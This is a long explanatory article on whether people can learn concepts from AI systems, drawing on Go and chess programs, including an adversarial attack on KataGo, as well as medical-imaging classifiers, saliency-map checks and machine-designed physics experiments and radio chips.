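It is harder to see how scientists could learn this way. In November 2026, Vzglyad's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), another summary of Huckins's excerpt, reported a caveat from Been Kim, the senior researcher on the AlphaZero study. Kim accepts that science has no obvious counterpart to chess puzzles, and that scientists are unlikely to be satisfied with solving problems by a method they can't explain to colleagues. Newsroom America attributes the same point to the magazine rather than Kim.

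Chess puzzles are unusually convenient for teaching concepts by example. AlphaZero's games supply thousands of positions, its search provides an answer to each, and anyone who doubts an answer can test it by playing on. With a protein or a new material, a single answer may take months of laboratory work, so a researcher may never see enough examples to learn to recognize the pattern.

A grandmaster who plays better after the lessons has benefited even if they can't say why. A chemist who reliably picks good molecules but can't say what they have in common also has a useful skill, but colleagues can't yet examine the reasoning or connect it with existing theory. For science, learning from examples would eventually have to lead to a description that other people can test.

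### What Go players learned from programs

Professional Go players have learned from superhuman programs on a much larger scale, though without a controlled experiment. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice, which required simulating 58 billion game patterns.

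Human players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more novel moves, meaning moves not previously seen in the records, and these became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

This study avoids some weaknesses of the chess experiment. Its sample is enormous, and the players were making decisions in real games, without the hint a puzzle gives that a special idea is available. But a comparison over time can't separate the effect of the programs from other changes in how professionals trained, and it can't show by itself whether players understood a program's ideas or imitated its moves. As in the chess experiment, quality was measured against a program, so playing more like a program would tend to count as playing better.

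In July 2026, the Go champion Shin Jin-seo started with two extra stones on the board and beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs, by two games to one. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *신공지능* credits his victory to treating AI as his teacher and playing as it does. He had spent most of his time with such programs, while few other professionals could hold out against KataGo in practice games even with a three-stone handicap. Because of his head start, the result shows a narrower gap between him and the program, not equality. We also can't tell from one exceptional player how much of the improvement came from the teaching.

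### A superhuman program with a bad concept

The same column wrongly states that nobody had beaten an AI since Lee Sedol won one game against AlphaGo in 2016. Players who knew of a flaw in Go programs had beaten them several times without a handicap.

Lee's win already hinted that strong programs might have weak spots. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* reports that people remember the match mainly for two moves, AlphaGo's move 37 and one by Lee, each of which one person in ten thousand would have thought of, by AlphaGo's estimate. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that Lee said in April 2026 that his winning move was a trick he tried because he could hardly win by normal means.

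Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such weaknesses systematically by training a second program to beat KataGo. In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't recognise the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

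The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it plays so poorly in general that human amateurs can beat it. Once people had studied its games, a strong human player could use the trick to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), including training on positions containing the trap. Newly trained attackers got past all three, mostly with variations of the same trick.

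KataGo's judgement of whether a group is safe works in almost every ordinary game, so its overall record is superhuman. But that record doesn't show that every concept behind it is reliable, because normal opponents hardly ever create the positions where KataGo's concept of a safe group fails. The classifier that recognises elephants by their skin has the same weakness.

The filters used on AlphaZero might not catch such a concept. A student network that copied KataGo's choices would also learn to misjudge the rings, and so would pass the teachability test. The mistake would probably look novel too, since people don't make it. Schut and colleagues may well have taught sound ideas, but showing this requires playing the positions out against opponents who try to refute those ideas.

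### Naming a pattern from pairs of faces

The grandmasters learned concepts from examples but never had to agree on a name for them. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used examples to get people to name a pattern that an algorithm had found. They studied how American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. An algorithm given only the pixels of a defendant's mug shot accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions, but its predictions did not show what in the face mattered.

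The researchers used a network that generates realistic faces, and gradually changed an artificial face in whatever direction raised or lowered the algorithm's prediction. This produced pairs that looked like versions of the same person, one with a higher predicted chance of being jailed than the other. A collection of real faces with high scores would not have helped much, because real faces differ in many ways at once. Volunteers compared many of the generated pairs, guessed which face in each had the higher prediction, and then described the difference in their own words.

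Many of them described how neat the person looked, which the researchers summarised as "well-groomed". Other people then rated real mug shots for grooming. Judges were less likely to jail defendants with higher ratings, and neither demographic characteristics such as race nor facial traits already known to psychologists explained the difference. The researchers then repeated the procedure for what grooming left unexplained and got a second description, "heavy-faced". Judges were also less likely to jail people with fuller faces.

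The second group of raters is essential because volunteers who compare pairs will always come up with some description, and it could be wrong, just as an automatic label for a feature can be. Other people can check "well-groomed" on photographs the volunteers never saw, so learning from examples led to the kind of description that Kim's caveat requires. The check has limits, because grooming might be correlated with something else that judges notice in court, and the two descriptions do not cover everything the algorithm responds to.

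People already had the concept of being well-groomed, but hadn't known that it was connected with jailing decisions. Comparing pairs works well when people have a word for the difference and only need help noticing it. AlphaZero's search also produces pairs, because each line it prefers can be compared with lines it rejected. A grandmaster who studied both might find it easier to say what the preferred lines have in common. This may not help if the concept is new, because there may be no ready word for it.

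## Medicine and biology: explaining a signal that experts cannot see

The volunteers who compared mug shots could name grooming because they already knew what a tidy person looks like. Eye doctors, by contrast, had never learned to tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph when networks began to do so. Doctors study these photographs for signs of disease. Each one shows the back of the eye, including the blood vessels, the fovea, which provides sharp central vision, and the optic disc, a pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

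In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on data from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex. For sex, the AUC was 0.97 both on 12,026 new patients from a British study and on 999 from American clinics that screen for diabetic eye disease. This means that a randomly chosen man's eye got a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

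To find out what the network used, the researchers made heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed most to an answer. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps for each risk factor, in shuffled order and without knowing which factor each map was for. For sex, they agreed that 78% of the maps highlighted the optic disc and 71% the vessels. But the maps came from smaller, less accurate networks trained separately, so they are only indirect evidence about the network that scored 0.97. A map also shows where a difference is but not what it is. If a map highlights the optic disc, the network could be using the disc's size, colour or edge, or the vessels that cross it.

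### Fourteen guesses about the retina

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used such maps only to generate guesses. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. With so little data, it reached an AUC of only 0.73 on one test set and 0.66 on another, but an identical network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

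The researchers' heat maps mostly highlighted the optic disc and the vessels. The researchers also altered photographs to raise the network's "male" or "female" score. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that resembled vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges, while the discs in the "female" versions faded. The researchers used these observations to form 14 hypotheses, each predicting which sex would have more of a measurable quantity. They tested all 14 on 100 photographs not used in training, then retested nine on another 400.

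The table shows the difference between the sexes at each stage, as a fraction of the standard deviation.

| Measurement | First 100 photographs | Next 400 | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| Number of vessel junctions | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| Area covered by vessels, upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
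| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |
| Area covered by vessels, whole image | 0.59 | 0.01 | no |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | no |
| Area covered by vessels, lower quarter nearest the temple | 0.51 | 0.05 | no |

Men had higher values on the four confirmed vessel measurements and a darker area around the disc. Every difference shrank in the retest, as expected, because choosing the largest differences in a small sample also selects some that are large by chance. Without the retest, the researchers would have reported with some confidence that men have a larger optic disc.

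Two details weaken the result a little. First, ten first-stage differences were significant at the usual 5% level, but the paper reports nine, and the retest omits vessel coverage around the fovea. Second, the published significance levels correspond to one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are defensible when each hypothesis specifies a direction, but total vessel length and coverage in the upper quarter would not have been significant in two-sided tests.

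The confirmed differences are also small. With a difference of 0.30, a randomly chosen man's eye would have more vessel junctions than a randomly chosen woman's about 58% of the time, whereas Poplin and colleagues' network ranked such pairs correctly 97% of the time. Three of the five differences, in branches, junctions and total length, reflect much the same thing, so combining them would add little. An earlier study by Yamashita and colleagues, cited by Delavari and colleagues, combined many retinal measurements and reached 77.9% accuracy, but it tested about 40 of them on the same data without correcting for the number of tests. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, from 2026, still describes the features behind the prediction as elusive.

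The findings could be taught. Delavari and colleagues showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, close to chance. After about 15 minutes of training, this rose to 65.9%. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved about as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%. An AUC measures how often a classifier would rank such pairs correctly, so people had come fairly close to the network's 0.73, though not to 0.97.

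The training included a description of the new features and 50 practice pairs with the answers. No group received the practice alone, so some of the improvement may have come from patterns people noticed for themselves. The experiment with grandmasters had the same weakness. The researchers also measured these features in eyes but didn't alter them to see how the network's predictions changed. They therefore showed that the sexes differ in these features, but not that the network relies on the differences.

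### Testing the heat maps on random networks

The simplest heat map is a gradient. If *S* is the network's score for an answer and *x* the image, the map shows for each pixel

∂*S* / ∂*x*

which is how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Researchers developed variants with cleaner-looking results. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers, and Grad-CAM calculates the gradient at a late layer, which gives a coarser map. Guided Grad-CAM, the method Delavari and colleagues used, multiplies the two.

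In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the top down, and made the maps again. If a map explains what the network has learned, randomising the weights should change it. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorising them, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

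Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

Some other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness. This can mislead, as a made-up image of four pixels shows. Two pixels are black background and two belong to a white digit.

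| Pixel | Brightness | Trained gradient | Trained map | Random gradient | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Digit | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Digit | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The signs and sizes differ, but both maps highlight the digit and leave the background dark. Someone looking for a sensible explanation could easily accept either. Adebayo and colleagues found the same thing in real networks, where maps of a bird still showed its outline after they randomised several groups of layers.

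This matters for the retina because the optic disc and the vessels are the most conspicuous shapes in the photograph, so a method that behaves like an edge detector would highlight them whatever the network had learned. Delavari and colleagues' maps are therefore weak evidence that their network used the disc and vessels. Their five findings don't depend on the maps, however, because a hypothesis that passes a test on new eyes is supported by that test, even if an unreliable map suggested it.

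*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's results depend on the task. If a picture contains only one object, any reasonable map will highlight that object, even for a random network. The researchers used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then passed the test, because it highlighted the relevant object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless. But a doctor can't check a map of a retina this way, because nobody knows which part of the retina is relevant. Mengaldo (2024), in *Explainable AI and the Scientific Method*, adds that different methods can produce different maps for the same model, and calls for explanations that are accurate, reproducible and understandable to scientists.

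### Race in X-rays

Heat maps were even less help with X-rays. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.97 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, and at least 0.96 on chest X-rays from a different hospital system. Networks could also predict race from CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck. Radiologists can't identify race from these images, so they might not notice if a diagnostic network used it and made more mistakes with Black patients.

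Race is a social category, and doctors know of no reliable sign of it in an X-ray. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tested several indirect explanations.

| Possible explanation | What the researchers tried | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predicting race from body mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density | Predicting race from density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Predicting race from both | 0.61 |
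| Different diseases | Predicting race from diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Different diseases | Using X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| Bone density | Training on X-rays with the brightest pixels dimmed | 0.94–0.96 |

The networks also did about equally well for men and women and for patients of different ages. None of these explanations is enough by itself, though the researchers say several could work in combination.

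They then damaged the images:

- They reduced the resolution. The AUC stayed above 0.95 down to 160 by 160 pixels, and was still better than chance at 4 by 4.
- They removed the coarse structure and kept only fine detail. Networks still did well on pictures that the radiologists could not even recognise as X-rays.
- They removed the fine detail. Performance dropped clearly only when the picture had become obviously blurred.
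- They added noise or blur to the test images alone, which lowered the AUC to 0.74–0.80 and 0.64–0.72.
- They divided each X-ray into nine squares. With any one square missing, the AUC for distinguishing White patients from others was 0.90 or 0.91. With only one square left, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.88.
- They covered the regions that heat maps had highlighted, and the AUC remained above 0.86.

The same information seems to be available in many parts of the image, so removing one clue tells researchers little. If two clues each reveal a patient's race, a network can still do well with only one of them. In most of these experiments, the researchers trained a new network on the altered images. Its success shows that those images still contain enough information to identify race, but the original network may have used something else. For example, if a new network succeeds on X-rays with dimmed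 bones, that doesn't show that a network trained on normal X-rays ignores the bones.

The 4 by 4 images offer a hint because their sixteen brightness values, though too few to show a rib, roughly record how light and dark are distributed. Both the patient's build and the X-ray machine's settings affect that distribution.

Banerjee and colleagues also froze a network trained to detect disease and fitted a new final layer to predict race, which gave an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. They conclude that such networks are likely to use racial cues in their decisions. But the experiment is a probe, so it doesn't show that the disease predictions depend on race.

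### Collarbones, eyeliner and other clues

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, looked for clues with a method similar to the one that produced the pairs of faces. They trained an image generator to preserve whatever affected a classifier's output, then searched for single visual attributes that changed that output. For each attribute, they produced versions of an image with more or less of it. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists discussed what had changed and why it might matter.

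The panel discussed three attributes that affected how the classifier predicted race from chest X-rays. More visible bones made it more likely to predict that a patient was Black, while a larger upper lung volume and higher collarbones made that prediction less likely. Collarbones appear higher in X-rays taken at the bedside with a portable machine, because the patient is usually lying back. In this dataset, the ratio of White to Black patients was higher among bedside images than among standard ones. The classifier may therefore have used collarbone height as a sign of the type of image, and the type of image as a sign of race.

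That explanation is still a hypothesis. The panel had expected the opposite relationship, because Black patients are hospitalized more often, and suggested that the make-up of the dataset might explain the result. But the hypothesis casts doubt on part of Banerjee and colleagues' argument. They had played down differences in how images were taken, partly because two of their datasets came from hospitals that imaged all patients in the same places and with the same processes. Even then, patients of different races may not get each type of image equally often. William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) gives more direct evidence. He found in two widely used datasets that technical aspects of taking and processing the images influence what networks predict about race. This accounts for part of the signal, but nobody has yet explained all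 of it.

Lang and colleagues found a clearer artefact in photographs of the outside of the eye. A classifier for low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, responded to eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and eyeliner also raised the predicted chance that the patient was female. Testing the classifier at another clinic might not expose the problem, because women there probably wear eyeliner too. Comparing only women of similar age would be a better test, because eyeliner should then be much less useful for predicting low haemoglobin.

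In another case, a thicker pale ring around the cornea made a classifier less likely to predict high blood sugar, even though both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel suspected that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. Photographs from a second clinic with a different referral policy would be a good test of this explanation.

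The retinal findings have passed some of these checks. Delavari and colleagues excluded diseased eyes, and the men and women in their two test sets were similar in age. In a later study of patients with diabetic eye disease, the team matched men and women for age, ethnicity, disease severity and blood sugar, according to the Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention*. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* found that networks could still predict the sex of these patients.

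But the 100 photographs and the 400 in the original study came from the same Vancouver hospital, so a pattern specific to that hospital could have held up in both tests. The data also did not include ethnicity. Lang and colleagues' own classifier for sex, which had an AUC of 0.94, responded instead to the visibility of the choroid, a layer of vessels behind the retina. It associated more visible vessels with men, the reverse of what earlier research had found. The panel suspected that short-sightedness or pigmentation differed between the men and women in the dataset. Pigmentation might also affect how dark the area around the optic disc looks, so the finding about that darkness especially needs checking in other populations.

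Measurements from a different instrument can help too. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion*, a 2026 study of normal eyes, found thinner retinas in women even after adjusting for eye length, but no sex difference in the density of small vessels around the fovea. The second result fits the Vancouver retest, in which the vessel-free zone at the fovea no longer differed between the sexes.

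The retinal investigation got further than the X-ray one because it produced quantities that anyone can measure without the network. Other researchers can test Delavari and colleagues' results by counting vessel junctions in another country. Banerjee and colleagues could not isolate any image feature for race, and Lang and colleagues' attributes are candidates that still need to be measured and tested without the network.

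### Features in models of proteins and DNA

In both medical cases, researchers began with a label, such as sex or race, and looked for what predicted it. Biologists have also used sparse autoencoders, which don't need a label, to list the features inside models of proteins and DNA. These models learn from sequences, such as the amino acids in a protein, much as language models learn from text.

Elana Simon and James Zou's *InterPLM* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a protein model from Meta. It found up to 2,548 features in a single layer that corresponded strongly to known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds other molecules. The features matched up to 143 concepts, so many features share a concept, perhaps because each responds to a particular version of it. By comparison, at most 46 individual neurons in a layer matched known concepts, covering 15 concepts.

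Other features were active in consistent patterns but matched no annotation. Simon and Zou had a language model describe these from examples, with the usual risk that the model would choose the nearest familiar idea. A feature without a match could be a concept biologists lack, or the database could be incomplete. Simon and Zou used features to suggest missing annotations for individual proteins. When such a suggestion is right, biologists learn something new about one protein using a concept they already had.

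*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Arc Institute and its collaborators that was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Some of the model's features correspond to boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, sites where proteins attach to DNA to control genes, and stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. The model rediscovered these important parts of biology without labels in its training data. This is a reason to take its unfamiliar features seriously, but it is not evidence that any one of them is real.

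To turn an unmatched feature into a finding, biologists would first have to check that it reappears when they retrain the sparse autoencoder, and that it doesn't merely mark a group of closely related proteins, which share many stretches of sequence inherited from a common ancestor. Then they could test a prediction. If a feature is strongest at three amino acids and seems to indicate an unknown binding site, changing those three should weaken binding more than changing three others that evolution has preserved equally well. They would need this comparison because changing almost any well-preserved part of a protein can damage it.

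## Experiments and devices designed by machines

When a computer designs an experiment, it produces a blueprint that lists every laser, mirror or strip of metal. Researchers can therefore see what the design contains, whereas they had to guess what the retinal and X-ray networks were using. They can also simulate the design to check that it works, though finding out why it works can still take weeks.

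The physicist Mario Krenn met this problem early. Scientific American's *Physicists Unleash AI to Devise Unthinkable Experiments* describes MELVIN, a program he and his colleagues at the University of Vienna wrote to design quantum experiments they would not have thought of themselves. Other groups have since performed experiments that MELVIN proposed. But Krenn's group needed days or even weeks to understand its output, according to a later report in Scientific American. They could understand the designs of its successor, Theseus, almost at once. Theseus represents experiments as graphs and removes the parts they don't need, as Krenn and Champion explain in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026).

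### Parts, score, search and pruning

Suppose physicists want four entangled photons that are either all in mode 0 (such as horizontal polarisation) or all in mode 1 (such as vertical). Entangled particles share one quantum state, so nobody can describe them separately. The physicists have crystals that each emit a pair of photons, one towards each of two detectors. In the graph, each detector is a point and each crystal is a line between two points.

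Four detectors, A to D, allow six lines, and the search starts with all of them. The physicists keep only the runs in which every detector receives exactly one photon. This can happen in three ways:

| Crystals that emit | Modes at A, B, C, D | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AB and CD | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| AC and BD | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| AD and BC | 0, 1, 1, 0 | *w* |

The score is the fidelity, which is 1 if the experiment produces exactly the target state and 0 if the two states have nothing in common. In this example,

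fidelity = 2 / (2 + *w*²)

The fidelity is 0.67 for *w* = 1, 0.89 for *w* = 0.5 and 1 for *w* = 0. An optimiser that follows the slope of this score will therefore weaken the third combination until it disappears, for instance by turning down AD. Crystal BC may still be on, but without AD it can't complete a set of four photons, so pruning removes it without lowering the fidelity. The finished graph has two pairs of crystals, one for each half of the target state. If BC had stayed, someone studying the design might have spent a long time looking for its purpose.

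Krenn and Champion describe learning from a readable design that Theseus found. The design produces heralded entanglement, in which a separate signal indicates that the entangled photons are present. The group immediately recognised the structure that made it work and extended it from photons with two possible states to photons with more. Being able to apply an idea to new cases without a full calculation is the philosophical criterion of understanding that inspired Theseus.

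Krenn's student Sören Arlt used a later program, PyTheus, to look for a better way to do entanglement swapping, which entangles two photons that have never interacted. Krenn at first took the program's design for a mistake. It looked nothing like the one Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues had proposed in the early 1990s. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, it was simpler and relied on multiphoton interference, which physicists knew from a separate area of research. Krenn's group confirmed the design mathematically. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and it worked.

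### A grid that contains every layout

The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves, ripples in space-time from events such as colliding black holes. In each of its two detectors, a partly reflecting mirror called a beam splitter sends laser light down two arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, and the detector measures this change using the returning light.

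Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better detector layouts in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025). They estimate that just ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts. They simulated a grid instead of trying these layouts one by one. Each cell has four mirrors around either a beam splitter or a device that routes light differently depending on its direction. A mirror set to let all the light through has no effect, so smooth changes in the settings can turn one layout into another. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable settings, and a five-by-five grid has 463.

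The score rewards sensitivity to gravitational waves and penalises light strong enough to cause damage. In simplified form, it is

score = Σ log(sensitivity at *f*) − *α* × (overload of mirrors and beam splitters) − *β* × (overload of light detectors)

where the sum covers 100 frequencies *f*, and *α* and *β* set the weight of each penalty. When the researchers used fewer frequencies, they got designs with narrow resonances at exactly the frequencies tested. Those designs scored well but would have made poor detectors.

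The optimiser, Urania, started from a pool of thousands of designs, some random and some taken from searches with other targets. It repeatedly picked designs from the pool, favouring the better ones, and adjusted their settings to improve the score. Other processes removed elements that did not affect the sensitivity and added the simpler versions to the pool. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours. Scores barely changed for long periods and then jumped when the search found a new strategy.

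### How much better the detectors are

The researchers compared their designs with Voyager, a proposed next-generation LIGO detector. To make the comparison fair, they first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target. If the tuning found Voyager's best settings, a design that still does better should do so because of its layout.

| Target | Frequencies | Designs | Largest gain over tuned Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager |
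|---|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 7 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 10 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 3 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 39 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

The paper's text mentions 50 successful designs, but its counts for the four targets add up to 59, which is also the number in its chart.

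The largest gains are much higher than the average ones. On average across the supernova range, the best design is about 1.6 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. For neutron-star mergers, the average gain is 4.1. Doubling the sensitivity doubles the distance at which a detector can pick up the same event, which multiplies the volume of space it covers by eight. The average gains could therefore raise the number of detectable events by factors of 3.8 and 68.7. Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that LIGO's sensitivity would have been 10 or 15% better all along if the machine's insights had been available during construction. This smaller estimate is for an existing detector, so it doesn't contradict the table.

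All the gains in the table come from simulations that include quantum noise and laser noise but not thermal noise, the random motion of warm mirror coatings. The researchers calculated thermal noise for simplified versions of their designs and found it unacceptably high in those with very short cavities between mirrors. They reran the optimisation with a minimum cavity length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres, which helped, but the general-purpose design would still need better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies. Some parts would also be hard to make. For example, some beam splitters would need a reflectivity accurate to about 0.1%, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*.

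### The designs that researchers could explain

Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first designs had "no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything". Automatic pruning removed most of the lasers, but the researchers also had to simplify designs by hand. For example, they replaced a group of mirrors with one mirror if the group only shifted the light's phase. They explain three of the 59 designs in detail.

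All three designs, and most of the others examined, share an unusual layout. In LIGO, one laser feeds both arms through the beam splitter. In the new layout, each arm has its own laser, and the beam splitter is at the corner of the L. If the lasers are exactly out of step, their light leaves the beam splitter's two outputs with opposite signs, while the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign at both. A mirror across one output combines the two outputs. In an idealised case, the laser light adds up to 1 − 1 = 0 and the signal to 1 + 1 = 2. The general-purpose design uses two 36-watt lasers, whereas Voyager needs a 152-watt laser.

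A layout that appears repeatedly is probably useful, but these searches were not fully independent. Some started from solutions to other targets, so the layout may have carried over from those solutions.

The general-purpose design also sends the signal through a three-kilometre filter. Brighter light pushes a mirror slightly further and changes the distance the light travels, so fluctuations in its brightness are linked to fluctuations in its timing. The filter uses this link to cancel some of the noise. According to Quanta Magazine, it took months to understand a three-kilometre addition that circulates the light before it reaches the detector. The team concluded that this addition probably relied on principles that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

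The researchers could test their explanation of the supernova design. The design contains a 17-metre cavity between two mirrors that weigh only 10 grams each, which light can easily push. In the simulation, they gave every mirror infinite mass so that light could not move it. Comparing the two versions showed that the moving mirrors amplify the signal about a thousandfold but the noise only slightly. Physicists already knew that light pressure can act like a spring in a detector, and Krenn and colleagues describe this design as a new generalisation of that effect.

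The researchers call the neutron-star design the least intuitive of the three. They gave up half its sensitivity to get a version simple enough to explain, so their explanation does not fully account for the original's performance. Much about the rest of the collection remains unexplained. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, says that many of the tricks and techniques are still completely alien to the researchers.

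### Radio chips without a template

Engineers who design radio chips usually start from a familiar template, such as a spiral of metal, and adjust its dimensions. In inverse design, they specify how the part should behave and let a computer search for a shape. At Princeton, Kaushik Sengupta's group trained neural networks to predict how almost any pattern of metal will affect radio signals, so the search needs fewer slow simulations.

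In *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), the group measured an amplifier with such a pattern on the chip. It delivered 16.7 to 19.5 dBm (about 47 to 89 milliwatts) between 30 and 94 GHz, with an efficiency of 16 to 24.7%. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (2024), by Karahan, Liu and colleagues, extended the method to more kinds of structures and to complete broadband circuits, which it can design in minutes. Sengupta said that humans "cannot really understand" the resulting shapes. Live Science's *Humans cannot really understand them* reports that the manufactured chips outperformed existing designs. Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* reports that the system also produces faulty layouts that people have to catch.

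Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California get equally strange chips without a neural network. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes their method. The program divides up to seven layers of metal into tiny pixels and starts from a simple shape such as a spiral. It adds or removes metal at random, simulates the circuit after each change, and keeps the change only if performance improves. One component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts, about the number of ways to make each of 1,076 pixels either metal or empty.

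Tower Semiconductor manufactured the chips. *Topology-Optimized Nonintuitive Multilayered mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* reports amplifiers with a peak efficiency above 30% and an output above 17.3 dBm, or about 54 milliwatts, in an area of less than 0.08 square millimetres. The efficiency is higher than the 2023 Princeton amplifier's, but the two are not directly comparable because the Princeton figures cover a very wide range of frequencies. Hashemi has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years and says he can't explain why the program's designs are better than his.

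### Does a strange design need a strange concept?

The program that flips pixels has no trained model that could contain a concept. It compares the score before and after each change, and nothing in it groups layouts into kinds. The same is true of Urania, which works from a physics simulator. So however odd their designs look, they can't be evidence that the programs have concepts different from human ones.

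Such searches rarely produce tidy designs because so few of the possible designs are tidy. A square of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, but only 2⁵⁰ of them are the same on the left and right, so a pattern chosen at random has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of being symmetrical. Unless symmetry improves the score or the rules of the search enforce it, an optimiser is unlikely to end up with a symmetrical pattern. People prefer symmetrical designs partly because they are easier to analyse, but the score does not measure ease of analysis.

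Engineers also like to divide a device into modules that they can design and test separately. Gruet describes a low-noise amplifier in which every stage looks wrong by textbook standards, but the stages work very well together. Their faults may cancel out. If one stage amplifies high frequencies too much and the next too little, the whole amplifier can still amplify all frequencies equally. An engineer who designed each stage separately would probably have corrected both faults, but in a search that scores only the whole device, correcting them would not raise the score.

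The Princeton networks, by contrast, learned from examples, so they may well encode distinctions that engineers don't make. An odd layout is poor evidence of this, since the search would probably produce odd layouts even if a perfect simulator replaced the network. To find such a distinction, researchers would have to examine the network's activations, as they did with AlphaZero.

A design can teach people a concept even if the program that found it has none. The thousandfold amplification in the supernova detector is a physical effect that physicists can learn to use, whatever process led to the design. But a design may instead work through hundreds of small interactions that cannot be described briefly. Nobody yet knows whether the pixel chips work this way or through an effect that people could learn to use.

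Removing parts of a machine-designed device is one way to find out how it works. If a chip keeps most of its performance with only a few patches of metal left, those patches are a good place to start looking for an explanation. Testing parts one at a time can mislead, though, because two parts may be able to substitute for each other, as the clues to race in X-rays can.

### One program for a whole family

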